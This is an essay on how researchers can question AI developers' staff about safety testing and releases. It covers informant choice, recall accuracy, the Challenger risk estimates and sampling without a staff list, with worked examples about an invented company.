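# Finding out what AI developers' staff do and believe about safety, and whom their answers represent

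## What staff are asked, and why their answers differ

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety work deals with people who use a model to do serious harm, for instance in a cyberattack, and with models that do things their makers did not intend. The companies publish safety policies and test results, but these rarely show how long the testers had, which tests they wanted to run and could not, or who argued against a launch and lost. Researchers, auditors, journalists and officials depend largely on current and former staff for that information.

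AI developers' staff disagree with one another about safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a split among staff over whether to release, or even continue training, the strongest models. Any such disagreement comes partly from differences in judgement and temperament, and partly because people in different jobs see different things and interviewers, without noticing, ask them different kinds of question.

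### The groups and their vantage points

Eight groups matter for most safety questions, though the lines between them vary from company to company.

| Group | What its members usually see | What they may lose by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, which makes models stronger | Training runs and the first signs of what a new model can do | Shares that have not yet vested, and the computing power their work needs |
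| Safety research | Test results, weak safeguards, requests that managers turned down | The job, access to the models, the goodwill of the teams they examine |
| Product engineering | Launch dates, customers' demands, faults that show up in use | Promotion, and standing in a team with a deadline |
| Security and infrastructure | Access rights, system logs, break-ins | Their own access; most of what they know is confidential, so almost any detail can breach a rule |
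| Policy and communications | What the company tells governments and the press, and what it cut from earlier drafts | A post that consists in speaking for the company |
| Leadership | Final decisions, finances, talks with the board | Investors' confidence, share value, a legal position |
| Contractors | One slice, such as a batch of test questions, often without the result | The next contract |
| Former staff | A past period in some depth, and little after it | Remaining shares, references, work elsewhere in a small industry |

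Reorganisations change which staff know what. In 2025 OpenAI spread its preparedness work (testing for catastrophic risks and guarding against them) over several teams and gave governance to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, according to a spokesperson in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A member of one of those teams may know the test results thoroughly but the safeguards only by hearsay. The company's written framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees fill some of the gap by requesting a summary of the results and of the committee's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A summary gives less detail than the tester saw, so an interviewer needs to know whether a person's answer comes from the tests themselves or from a summary.

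The risks people take are harder to measure, and the best figures come from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 and found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of them and career damage in 43 to 57 percent. (The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear.) They drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, which probably leave out people who reported something quietly and kept their jobs, and people whose employers pushed them out before anyone had heard of them. Accusing an employer of wrongdoing is also a much bigger step than answering a researcher's questions.

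The line between speaking openly and mishandling sensitive information can be unclear. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who said it had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of the three said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, had been his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

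The risk of speaking out also depends on rank. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for elite researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers have more to lose than almost anyone else at the company, but less reason to fear dismissal because they are hard to replace. Contractors lack that pay and leverage, and often have less legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that extending whistleblower protection to them may require new reporting channels and legal frameworks. Some US government agencies have official channels for dissent, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), some of these are open only to direct government employees, and fear of retaliation has often kept even those employees from using them.

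### Four kinds of question

A researcher who asks whether a company tests its models properly before releasing them is asking at least four questions, and no single person is the right one to answer them all.

Some questions are about what happened, such as whether testers finished the cyberattack tests on a model before launch day. The few people who ran the tests know the answer firsthand, but the head of policy probably heard it from someone else. Because people misremember dates and the order of events, interviewers can check their answers against records made at the time, such as a test log, a message announcing the results, or the release approval.

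To learn how long testers usually get, it is better to ask someone who has been through five launches than someone who ran one test, even an honest one. Wrong answers usually describe the written procedure, which may allow three weeks when testers in fact get one. Asking about recent launches one at a time and checking the answers against dates reveals the difference.

Researchers sometimes ask staff for an opinion, such as whether they think the testing was good enough. Only the person asked knows what she thinks, and no log can refute her answer. An engineer may sincerely think the tests were fine even if she is wrong about them. The results can still mislead if she shades her answer because her manager might see it, or if the people who agreed to talk differ from those who declined. The researcher therefore has to check the conditions under which people were asked and how they were chosen.

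A question that asks staff for a probability needs to specify an event that people could later recognise and a period in which it must occur. One example is "What is the probability that, within a year of release, someone uses this model in a cyberattack that costs its victims more than 100 million dollars?" "How likely is a disaster?" specifies neither, and two people who both answer "5 percent" may have different disasters in mind. Unlike a report of a belief, a probability can be sincere and still badly wrong. The researcher can compare it with how often similar things have happened, with the person's record on earlier forecasts, and with the person's other answers. For example, nobody should give a cyberattack by one route a higher probability than a cyberattack by any route.

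The statement "staff say testing is rushed" could rest on any of the first three questions, and a reader needs to know which.

The same person can also answer in two capacities. A tester who says that she is worried is a respondent, someone who answers about her own views or conduct. When she adds that most of her team is worried, she is acting as a key informant, someone the researcher consults for what she knows about a group or organisation. Ten respondents provide data about ten people, whereas ten key informants from one team provide impressions of that team, perhaps all drawn from the same conversations.

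### Whose answers they are

The target population is everyone the researcher means to describe, such as all current technical staff at one company. A sampling frame is the list from which the researcher picks people, or a substitute for one, since outsiders rarely have a staff directory. A stratum is a part of the population that the researcher samples separately, such as safety researchers or contractors, so that the sample includes enough people from small groups.

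Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) recruited participants for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* without a list to sample from. They invited 182 researchers to talk about AI systems that do AI research, and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a frontier developer. All eleven were research scientists, so the interviews included no product engineers, security specialists, policy officers or contractors from those companies.

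Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues say that their sampling was not random, so the result does not show that 80 percent of AI researchers, or of the staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, share this view, nor do they claim it does. The mix of participants matters because answers varied with employer. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear technical path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

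The overall result depends on the mix of staff interviewed. Suppose 90 percent of a company's safety researchers and 30 percent of its product engineers think testing is rushed, and the engineers outnumber the safety researchers nine to one. A researcher who interviews ten people from each group should expect about 60 percent to say testing is rushed, but the true figure for the two groups together is 36 percent (a tenth of 90 plus nine tenths of 30). Stratified sampling like this is good for comparing the groups, but it gives the wrong total unless the researcher weights each group by its size.

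A sample is representative only of a stated population on a stated question, so a sample that suits one question may not suit another. A random draw from the whole staff would work well for finding out what employees believe about testing, but badly for finding out whether the testers finished on time, since nearly everyone drawn would not know.

Triangulation means checking a claim against sources or methods whose errors are likely to differ. If three colleagues learned of a delay at the same meeting, their accounts count as one source. A tester's memory and a dated log count as separate sources, because the log stays the same even if the tester forgets.

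### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that if the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

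He gave each group's estimate of the probability that the main engines would fail. NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Management's figure for the engines was the same as its figure for the loss of the whole vehicle. Taken literally, the two figures leave no chance of losing the vehicle through any other failure, such as the booster failure that destroyed Challenger.

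A researcher who asked only managers would have reported that the shuttle was safe enough for ordinary passengers. One who asked only the Marshall engineers would have expected an engine failure to end a mission about once in 300 flights. One who deliberately chose engineers over managers, but asked only those at Rocketdyne, would have heard an estimated failure rate about thirty times lower than Marshall's. Engineers could not be treated as a single group, because answers varied with employer as well as job.

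Feynman compared the opinions with failure records. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought a rate below 1 in 100 was possible with special care, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation. He concluded from the pattern of those failures that undiscovered faults alone ruled out a failure rate below 1 in 500.

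NASA officials objected that the rocket count came from unmanned flights. They had written that the probability of success for a manned vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials had answered a question about probability with what reads like a statement of policy, and an interviewer who asks staff at an AI company about risk can easily get the same sort of answer.

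He offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they and their engineers had hardly been communicating. Managers who did not believe the figure might have given a different one in a confidential interview, but those who did would have repeated it, and only the engineers or the records could have corrected it.

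Feynman's appendix is not a survey. Some of his interviews were informal, he did not report how many people gave each figure, and he talked to them after the accident, when doubts come to mind more easily. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

### From employees' views to a company's conduct

Even a researcher who learned exactly what every employee of a company believed might not be able to predict how the company would behave. Vojta Kovarik argues this in a LessWrong post, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. He imagines a company choosing between two options. The first has a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, while the second is certain to lose the company 20 percent of its market share. If the company cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so it prefers a 10 percent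 chance of losing everything to a certain loss of 20 percent. Kovarik's point is that the company might take this gamble even if every employee would rather it did not.

Kovarik lists several ways this could come about without anyone planning it. The company may hire people whose estimate of the danger is low. If the true risk is 10 percent and guesses scatter around that, a firm that recruits from the bottom of the range ends up with staff who sincerely believe the risk is acceptable. It may fire dissenters, so that each employee reasons that objecting would only bring in a more compliant replacement. It may divide information, so that each of three teams knows only one of the three facts needed to recognize the danger. Managers may promote people, and fund safety work, according to how much they help revenue. Kovarik offers the list as proof that this is possible, and says explicitly that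 it is not an empirical description of any real company.

The hiring mechanism should worry a survey researcher most. Even with a complete staff list, full anonymity and an answer from every employee, the survey would produce a sincere and reassuring result that was wrong, because the staff's views, though accurately measured, would not reflect the evidence.

A commenter who works at OpenAI partly agreed. He wrote that selective hiring is very real, but that much of it is self-selection, because people who worry about extinction either refuse to join or join, find the work stressful and leave. He thought compartmentalisation was a minor factor, at least so far. He said safety projects do get a boost when they also improve the product or prevent an embarrassing failure. He knew of only one dismissal that was arguably for acting on such worries, and he called the circumstances complicated.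 He wrote this before the disputed dismissals of October 2026.

He also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not regard extinction from advanced AI as a serious prospect. That seems to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which every participant then at a frontier company engaged with scenarios of runaway AI progress and reported regular discussion of them at work. The accounts may both be right, because the interviews covered seven research scientists who had agreed to be interviewed on that subject, while he was a key informant guessing about a whole workforce, most of whom do other work.

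Another commenter thought Kovarik had left out a motive at least as important as the ones he listed. Many employees accept their company's risks because they believe its collapse would give power to somebody worse. The commenter did not think this belief was obviously mistaken, but found it worrying that people at so many rival companies hold it about their own. An employee with this motive can honestly tell a researcher both "I support the launch" and "I think the launch is dangerous."

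Staff do sometimes change what a company does, which is a more direct challenge to Kovarik. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that the few people able to build frontier models hold more power than their executives, because a company may not survive losing them. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in late 2023, and he returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors, as Fortune (2025) recounts. Curi gives more recent examples from policy. OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another 25 million dollars to a political group that some researchers had criticised, and researchers say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson instead credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay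 from the same forum, argues that even ten thoughtful staff could substantially reduce the risk from a careless developer.

These cases show that staff have influence when they are scarce and act together, but not that a company does what its staff prefer. The Altman episode was a fight over who should run the company, the others concern lobbying and donations, and in none of them did employees stop a launch. The Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee could halt a release, and that the leaders control the budgets. Asking how many safety staff would like to delay a launch therefore reveals little about whether they can. It is more useful for a researcher to ask when one of them last tried, who made the decision, and what happened to the launch date.

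## Choosing key informants and knowing how far to trust them

A researcher who wants to find out who kept a launch date despite a tester's objection needs to talk to someone who was close to the decision, and then judge how much of that person's account to believe. Anthropologists faced both problems long before AI companies existed, because they often learned about a community by talking at length with a few of its members.

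### Tremblay's criteria

Tremblay (1957), in *The Key Informant Technique*, turned that habit into a procedure. As part of a Cornell University team studying a county in Nova Scotia, he had to identify the county's poorest and richest communities. The county was too large for a full survey, and most residents knew too little of it to compare its communities. He therefore did what he called "selectively sampling specialized knowledge" instead of drawing a random sample of people.

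His ideal informant met five criteria. The informant's role should bring continuous contact with the information, and the informant should have absorbed it. The informant should also be willing to share it, able to explain it clearly to an outsider, and impartial, or at least biased in ways the researcher knows about.

A researcher can establish only a potential informant's role in advance. Tremblay began with 52 posts whose holders should know about local wealth, such as bankers, doctors, municipal councillors and sawmill owners. He ended up with 28 informants, who between them held 26 of the listed posts and 15 others, including priest, tax collector and garage owner. Some people on the list turned out to know little, a few could not get on with the interviewer, and several suggested others who knew more. He lost two bankers because they seemed to need permission from head offices in Montreal,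 which would have arrived after his deadline. Engineers at AI developers can cause the same delay if they have to clear interviews with the press office.

Tremblay's 28 is a typical number for this kind of work. *Conducting Key Informant Interviews* (1996), a guide from the US foreign aid agency USAID, describes interviews with 15 to 35 people chosen for their first-hand knowledge. For a narrow question about an AI model, there may be fewer than 15 such people.

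Tremblay kept testing his informants as he interviewed them. He looked for contradictions within each account, noted how much each person could tell him, and compared accounts with one another. When someone knew more than he expected, he asked how they knew it. One man, who described the finances and social ties of families in one area in surprising detail, cited years of fund-raising, a career as a newspaper reporter, and work on local committees for tax, schools and police. It is also worth asking staff at an AI company how they know something, because "I ran the test", "I read the summary" and "everyone knows that" deserve very different amounts of trust.

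### Four people at one company

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company properly tested a new model's ability to help with cyberattacks. She can approach the head of the safety team, a mid-level engineer, an executive, and someone who left a year ago.

The safety lead has the best role for an informant because she sees the test results and the requests that managers turned down, though she may not know their reasons. She writes reports as part of her job, so she can probably explain what she knows clearly. She may not be willing to talk, especially since the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI. She is also assessing her own team's work, which could bias her in either direction. She may defend tests she designed, or stress their gaps because she wants more staff and computing power.

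The engineer, who maintains the testing software, would not appear on most lists of important people at the company, just as Tremblay's list had no garage owner. But he may be the only one of the four who knows that the test crashed twice and ran for nine hours instead of forty. Outside his own work he may know little more than office gossip, and he may explain himself badly to someone who has never used the software.

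Researchers who study networks of organisations usually take the person with the most senior job title in each organisation as their only informant. *Tenure trumps title* (Beacom and Valente, 2019) questions this practice. Its title favours length of service, which is easy to ask about. An engineer who has worked on six launches can compare more launches than a vice-president who joined last spring.

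An executive's role covers the whole company, but much of what reaches her has been summarized by someone else. She may have read only two of the forty test reports she received. She speaks well and may be glad to talk, at least about the company's official position. She may be the best available source on what leadership decided and what reasons it gave at the time. She is a poor judge of whether the testing was adequate, because she is responsible for the decision to launch, much as NASA's managers were.

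The researcher should first find out when the former employee left and whether the model existed by then. He may know as much as anyone about the launches he worked on. He may also speak more freely than current staff, unless he still holds shares or needs a reference. The researcher can at least ask him why he left, since resigning over safety, losing his job in a dispute, or taking a better offer from a competitor would each slant his account differently.

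The researcher found all four through their jobs. Lokot's *Whose Voices?* asks who decides that an informant is "key" and highlights the power and privilege surrounding the people who get that label. A list built from an organisation chart adopts the company's ranking of its staff and would probably omit the contractors who wrote the test questions. Informants' suggestions, which improved Tremblay's list, can add such people, although informants tend to suggest people they know.

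### When the best informed have the most at stake

Someone who spent six months designing a cyberattack test knows its faults well, but also has a lot to lose if an outsider publishes them. Such work gives people both knowledge and a stake, so a researcher who insists on impartial informants will tend to find people who know little. Relying on volunteers is also a problem, because the people most eager to talk may have a grievance or a message to promote, while a contented engineer who knows more may see no reason to reply.

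Tremblay treated impartiality as an ideal that he did not expect informants to meet. He asked researchers to know an informant's biases, such as those that come from social class, and allow for them. A known bias can also help a researcher judge a claim. If an executive who pushed for a launch admits that the testers got one week instead of three, her admission deserves more weight than the same claim from an opponent of the launch, because it goes against her own interest. This reasoning fails if the researcher has misread her interest, for example because she is trying to blame a rival who ran the testing.

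Impartiality matters less when other evidence can reveal a biased answer. To learn when a test finished, it is better to ask a partisan who ran it than a neutral colleague who heard about it, because her answer can be checked against the test log. A log can't show whether the test was adequate, so on that question it is safer to ask both the test's designer and someone who probably has the opposite bias, such as the product manager who wanted to launch. If both say the test missed the most dangerous attacks, bias is an unlikely explanation, although they may both be repeating what a third person told them.

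### How informants do against ballots and records

Tremblay's article explains how to choose informants but does not test whether their judgements were right, a test he planned to publish later. The psychologist Donald Campbell had tested informants' judgements in 1955. Three informants ranked the morale of ten submarine crews they did not belong to, and every crew member filled out an anonymous ballot on morale. The informants' ranking and the ranking from the ballots correlated at .9, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

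That is an impressive result for outsiders judging something as vague as morale. Comparing crews probably helped, because an informant who overestimates every crew's morale will still rank the crews correctly. For the same reason, the ranking cannot show whether morale was good on any of the boats. With only ten crews, the true correlation could also be as low as about .6 by the usual approximation.

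Agreement between measures of morale is not always so close. Webb and Hollander (1956), in *Comparison of 3 Morale Measures*, studied 210 naval aviation cadets. They gave the cadets an attitude survey, asked them to rate their own interest and enthusiasm, and had them nominate peers in order to estimate each cadet's morale. The three measures correlated with one another at only about .4. Webb and Hollander then compared each of them with who completed the training and who withdrew. The correlation was .90 for the peers' judgements, .83 for the self-ratings and .30 for the attitude survey. A researcher who had taken the survey as the truth would have marked the peers down for disagreeing with it, although they were the best guide to who would leave. (They may partly have noticed who was struggling, which is not quite the same thing as morale.)

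People do much worse at reporting events and habits. In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984) reviewed studies, several of them their own, that compared people's reports with observations or records. They concluded that on average about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way. In one of their own studies, deaf teletype users around Washington ranked each other by how often they communicated, and 25 of them then logged their messages for three weeks. The person a user communicated with most was among the four that user had ranked highest only 52 percent of the time. Across seven such experiments, which also covered radio amateurs, an office, a fraternity and an electronic mail network, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. The radio amateurs were no more accurate than anyone else, even though they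 routinely kept records.

Many of the important questions in an investigation of an AI company are about communication, such as who warned whom, who saw the test results before launch, and whether the safety team told leadership about a fault. A manager who says that nobody raised the problem with him may have read the message and forgotten it, and an engineer who says that she raised it may be thinking of a conversation with someone else. The messages, if the researcher can get them, are better evidence than either person's memory.

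The figure of one half is an average over small and large errors on very different subjects, so it does not mean that half of any given interview is false. Gray, in a study that Bernard and colleagues include, compared 433 British government employees' reports of sick leave with their official records for four and a half months. Of the 205 who had taken none, 192 (about 94 percent) said so. Of the 228 who had taken some, only 74 (about 32 percent) gave the right answer. Both groups were the same type of employee answering the same question, but only the second had details to remember. A tester may likewise be reliable on whether any test failed but not on how many did.

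Senior people can also misreport the past, even on subjects central to their jobs. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. In 58 percent of cases the later account did not match the earlier one, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed to be systematic, and Golden suggested that the executives had either forgotten or were presenting the past in a better light. A leader who explains in 2026 why the company released a model in 2024 may honestly give reasons that nobody had at the time.

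In *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined Golden's study and concluded that researchers can still use accounts of the past if the measure that produces them is reliable and valid enough. A vague question can produce mismatched answers even when memory hasn't failed, since a person who answers it differently on Monday and Friday will also answer it differently two years apart. "What was your safety strategy?" is much more open to this problem than "Did you approve the release before or after the cyberattack tests finished?", although the answer to the second question may still be wrong.

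### What makes an account more accurate

Recent events are easier to report, but recency helps less than one might expect. Bernard and colleagues cite figures showing that crime victims placed 73 percent of incidents from the previous three months in the correct month, compared with 60 percent of incidents up to six months old and 49 percent of those up to eleven months old. In the communication experiments, recency accounted for only 6 percent of accuracy. A researcher should interview soon after a launch if she can, but should not assume that staff will recall even last week's meetings accurately.

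Whether the informant could observe the thing at all matters more. Young and Young asked community leaders in rural Mexico when their community got electricity and what percentage of its people customarily ate eggs. The leaders agreed with one another and were right on public matters such as electricity, but they agreed very little about eggs, which people eat at home. At an AI company, a launch date is a public matter, but how many colleagues privately think the launch was a mistake is not. A safety lead may give a confident percentage without having any way to know it.

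Informants also fill gaps in their memory with what normally happens. The anthropologists D'Andrade and Shweder argue that people asked about the past often report which things go together in their culture instead of recalling the event. Kronenfeld and colleagues asked people leaving restaurants what the waiters and waitresses had been wearing. The customers agreed more closely about the waiters, although none of the restaurants had any waiters. Five engineers may likewise agree that an outside group tested a model before release because outside groups usually do. Bernard and colleagues open their review with a warning from a book on scientific method about "closely agreeing repetitions for irrelevant reasons".

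People sometimes misreport what they did in ways that make them look better. Of 736 Americans who had neither registered nor voted in the 1976 presidential election, 217 told Traugott and Katosh that they had voted. Of 1,417 who had registered and voted, only 27 denied voting. An interviewer should therefore be more cautious when a tester says she objected to a launch than when she says she let it pass, at least if the tester expects the interviewer to disapprove of the launch.

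*What drives key informant accuracy?* (2012) combines a meta-analysis of 127 studies from six marketing and management journals with an analysis of eight datasets that each had several informants. The meta-analysis examined reliability, or how consistent the reports are. The eight datasets were used to examine validity, or how well the reports capture what the researcher meant to measure. The paper hypothesised that accuracy is linked to the concept being measured, the informant, the organisation and the industry. An engineer who reports accurately on how a test ran may report poorly on how the company weighs safety against revenue, so a researcher has to judge each answer separately.

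The evidence favours questions about recent, concrete events that the informant could observe in her own work. General verdicts on a whole organisation deserve less trust, unless they are comparisons. Campbell's informants did well on an abstract matter when they had to rank ten crews. Tremblay asked his informants to pick out the poorest and richest communities before turning to those in between, and did not press people who felt unable to make finer distinctions. "Which of the last five launches had the most rushed testing?" is therefore a better question than "How rushed is testing here?"

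### One informant or several

| Question | Whom to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cyberattack tests finish before launch day? | One person who ran them | She saw it happen, and a log can confirm the date |
| Which test did you ask to run and not get? | The person who asked | It concerns her own recent work, and the request may survive in writing |
| Who told leadership about the fault, and when? | People on both sides of the conversation | People forget much of their communication |
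| How long do testers usually get? | Several people from different launches | One person may describe the official procedure or a single unusual launch |
| Which of the last five launches was the most rushed? | Two or three people who saw all five | Comparisons are easier than ratings, but each person saw different parts |
| Does the product team take the safety team's warnings seriously? | Members of both teams | Each side sees only its own half of the relationship |
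| Why did the company release a model two years ago? | Several people who were present | Memories change to fit later events, so documents from the time matter too |
| What share of staff thinks testing is adequate? | A sample of the staff, answering for themselves | Key informants can only guess at other people's private opinions |

The row about warnings concerns a relationship, which is harder to measure than a trait of one person. *On Measuring Organizational Relationships* deals with the same difficulty in manufacturing, using data from 51 companies on trust, influence and shared knowledge between 112 manufacturing groups and their colleagues in quality and research. A safety lead can say whether she trusts the product team, but the product team has to say whether the trust is mutual.

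Asking several informants helps only if each of them knows something and they do not all make the same mistake. If three people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If all three got their answer from the same meeting, the majority is no more reliable than any one of them. If their errors are independent but each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 35 percent of the time. Adding people who do not know can therefore make the majority answer less accurate, and researchers need a better method than counting votes when accounts differ.

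Cost and limited access are also arguments for relying on a single well-placed informant. An investigator with a deadline may find only one tester who is willing to talk. Very few people may have the relevant knowledge. Perhaps only two engineers ran a restricted test, and approaching the second may reveal to the company that the first has talked.

Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting interorganizational research using key informants*, considered why studies of relations between companies still tended to use single informants even though methodologists had recommended several. They examined two obstacles that may have put researchers off, the difficulty of selecting informants and the difficulty of getting their perceptions to agree. They proposed procedures for dealing with both and illustrated them with an example. If the obstacles are practical ones like these, they are reasons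 to plan a study better, but they don't make a single informant's answers more accurate.

Agreement between informants can be the wrong goal in research on safety. If the safety lead says a launch was rushed and the product manager says it wasn't, they may be using different standards, or one of them may not know what happened. A researcher who coaxes them into agreeing loses the chance to find out which.

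A working paper from Ruhr University Bochum, *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research*, challenges the idea that the best-informed person is the best choice. It uses two case studies in which knowledgeable top managers and the entire workforce assessed their organisation's "dynamic capabilities", roughly its ability to adapt to change. Groups of informants, with and without management responsibility, gave more accurate assessments than single top managers did. Two cases are not many, and the question was broad enough that nearly every employee sees something relevant to it. Whether a company takes safety seriously is a similar question, so the result is a good reason not to rely only on an interview with its chief executive.

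The working paper also discusses whether researchers should ask how much error they can accept instead of looking for the most knowledgeable informant. A reporter about to publish that a company skipped a test can accept very little error, and needs a document or a second independent source however good the first one is. A researcher deciding whom to interview next can act on one engineer's guess, because a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon.

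## Drawing a sample when there is no staff list

To find out what share of a company's staff thinks a release is under-tested, a researcher has to ask a sample of them. Textbook sampling methods start from a complete list of staff. Outsiders usually have to build a substitute, which will cover some groups much better than others.

Take an invented company with 2,000 staff.

| Group | Staff | Share who think the last release was under-tested | Names a researcher finds in public sources |
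|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 600 | 30% | 250 |
| Safety | 100 | 60% | 80 |
| Product | 900 | 15% | 50 |
| Infrastructure | 300 | 20% | 10 |
| Policy and leadership | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Whole company | 2,000 | 22% | 400 |

The researcher doesn't yet know the percentages she wants to find out. She has the 400 names, and she can estimate the size of each group from professional profiles, job advertisements and whatever the company has said about its headcount.

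### A substitute for the list

Before collecting names, she should write down whom the finding will describe, such as "everyone the company employed on release day, excluding contractors." "People at the company" is too vague, because it leaves open whether to count the contractors who wrote test questions or an engineer who left a week later. She also needs to define groups such as "safety staff," which may or may not include a product engineer who builds filters against dangerous requests. *Which Cases Do I Need?*, a review of qualitative methods, argues that most qualitative researchers construct their cases in this way, by deciding where a social category begins and ends.

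Four public sources supply most of the names.

| Source | Whom it finds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists of research papers | Researchers who publish | Product and infrastructure staff, recent hires, anyone on confidential work |
| Credits in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models | People who built or tested a particular model, if the card names them | Contractors, and everyone at a company that credits only itself |
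| Professional profiles | People in every function, including former staff | Security staff and others who hide their employer |
| Conference programmes and attendee lists | Senior researchers, and policy staff who speak in public | Junior staff, and people whose managers don't send them |

Each source also has its own errors. A paper may come out months after one of its authors has moved to a competitor. A profile that gives only "member of technical staff" could belong to a safety researcher or a database engineer. Whoever draws the sample therefore has to merge the lists, remove duplicates and check where people work now.

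Her 400 names include 80 percent of the safety staff and less than 6 percent of the product staff. If she draws 40 of them at random, she should expect 25 from capabilities, eight from safety, five from product and one from each of the other groups. About 33 percent of such a sample would call the release under-tested, when the true figure is 22 percent. This error comes entirely from the list, since the draw itself is random.

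She can look for such gaps without knowing the true numbers. If she finds 30 product engineers elsewhere, for example among speakers at the company's developer events, and only two of them are on her list, the list covers product engineers poorly.

### Strata, quotas and refusals

Dividing the staff into strata is worthwhile only where answers are likely to differ. Function matters most, because safety staff are four times as likely as product staff to call the release under-tested. Seniority matters if managers mostly see summaries of test results, and tenure matters for questions that compare launches. Former staff need their own stratum because, although they may explain a great deal, they don't belong in a percentage that describes current employees. In a study of several companies, each company should also be a stratum, or the one whose staff are most willing to talk will dominate the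 results.

Combining five functions, three levels of seniority, two lengths of service and current or former employment gives 60 strata at one company. A researcher with 40 interviews can't fill them, and people in a stratum of only two or three would be easy to identify. She can instead set a quota for each function and looser limits for the other characteristics, such as at least ten people hired in the past year and no more than ten managers.

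A quota sets how many people to take from each stratum, but not which ones. If a researcher writes to all 50 product engineers on her list and takes the first eight who reply, she gets people with spare time and a strong interest in the subject. She would do better to shuffle the names, write to a few at a time, and send reminders before moving on to the next few.

She should also log everyone she approaches, noting their stratum, where she found their name, and whether they agreed, refused, never answered or had left the company. *How many cases do I need?* (Small 2009), a sociologist's critique of how interviewers choose participants, calls the number of refusals an "often buried detail". That number can be large. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get 25 interviews, and at that rate eight safety interviews would take about 58 invitations, more than half of the invented company's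 safety staff. Without the log, nobody can later work out how much nonresponse bias (the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't) could have changed the result.

### Two quick samples

The researcher could avoid most of this work by using snowball sampling, in which someone she knows on the safety team introduces her to colleagues, who introduce her to others. Suppose this brings her 12 people from safety, five from capabilities and three from product. She should expect 46 percent of them to call the release under-tested, about twice the true figure.

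Or she could ask the company to arrange 20 interviews. Managers might offer her ten people from policy and leadership, six from product and four from capabilities, and she should then expect about 16 percent of them to be worried about the testing. This sample looks better only because most staff in this invented example are satisfied with the testing. If most of the engineers were worried, a sample with so many policy staff and leaders would be much less accurate. The 16 percent also assumes that managers picked people at random within each group. If they picked satisfied people, the figure could be zero.

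Interviewing more people would not reduce either error. A hundred people in the same proportions would still give 46 or 16 percent, and the larger sample would make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Small defends snowballing against the charge that it is more biased than a random draw. He imagines a student who telephones 100 randomly chosen strangers to ask for a two-hour interview. Sixty hang up, and she interviews 35. With personal referrals, Small guesses, she might have interviewed 75 out of 100. Both methods are biased by statistical standards, because her random sample overrepresents people who will confide in a stranger and a snowball sample overrepresents one circle of acquaintances. His argument is especially strong at AI companies, where people have good reasons to turn a stranger away. But a high acceptance rate doesn't help reach people whom nobody in the chain knows,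 and the invented snowball sample reached none of the 300 infrastructure staff.

### Dividing 40 interviews

If the researcher knows roughly how large the groups are, she can correct for an uneven mix by weighting each group's result by its share of the staff. Suppose she interviews eight people from each of the five groups. Pooling the 40 answers would give 27 percent on average, because safety staff make up a fifth of the sample but only a twentieth of the company. The weighted average is 0.30 × 30 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.45 × 15 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 10, or about 22 percent, the correct figure.

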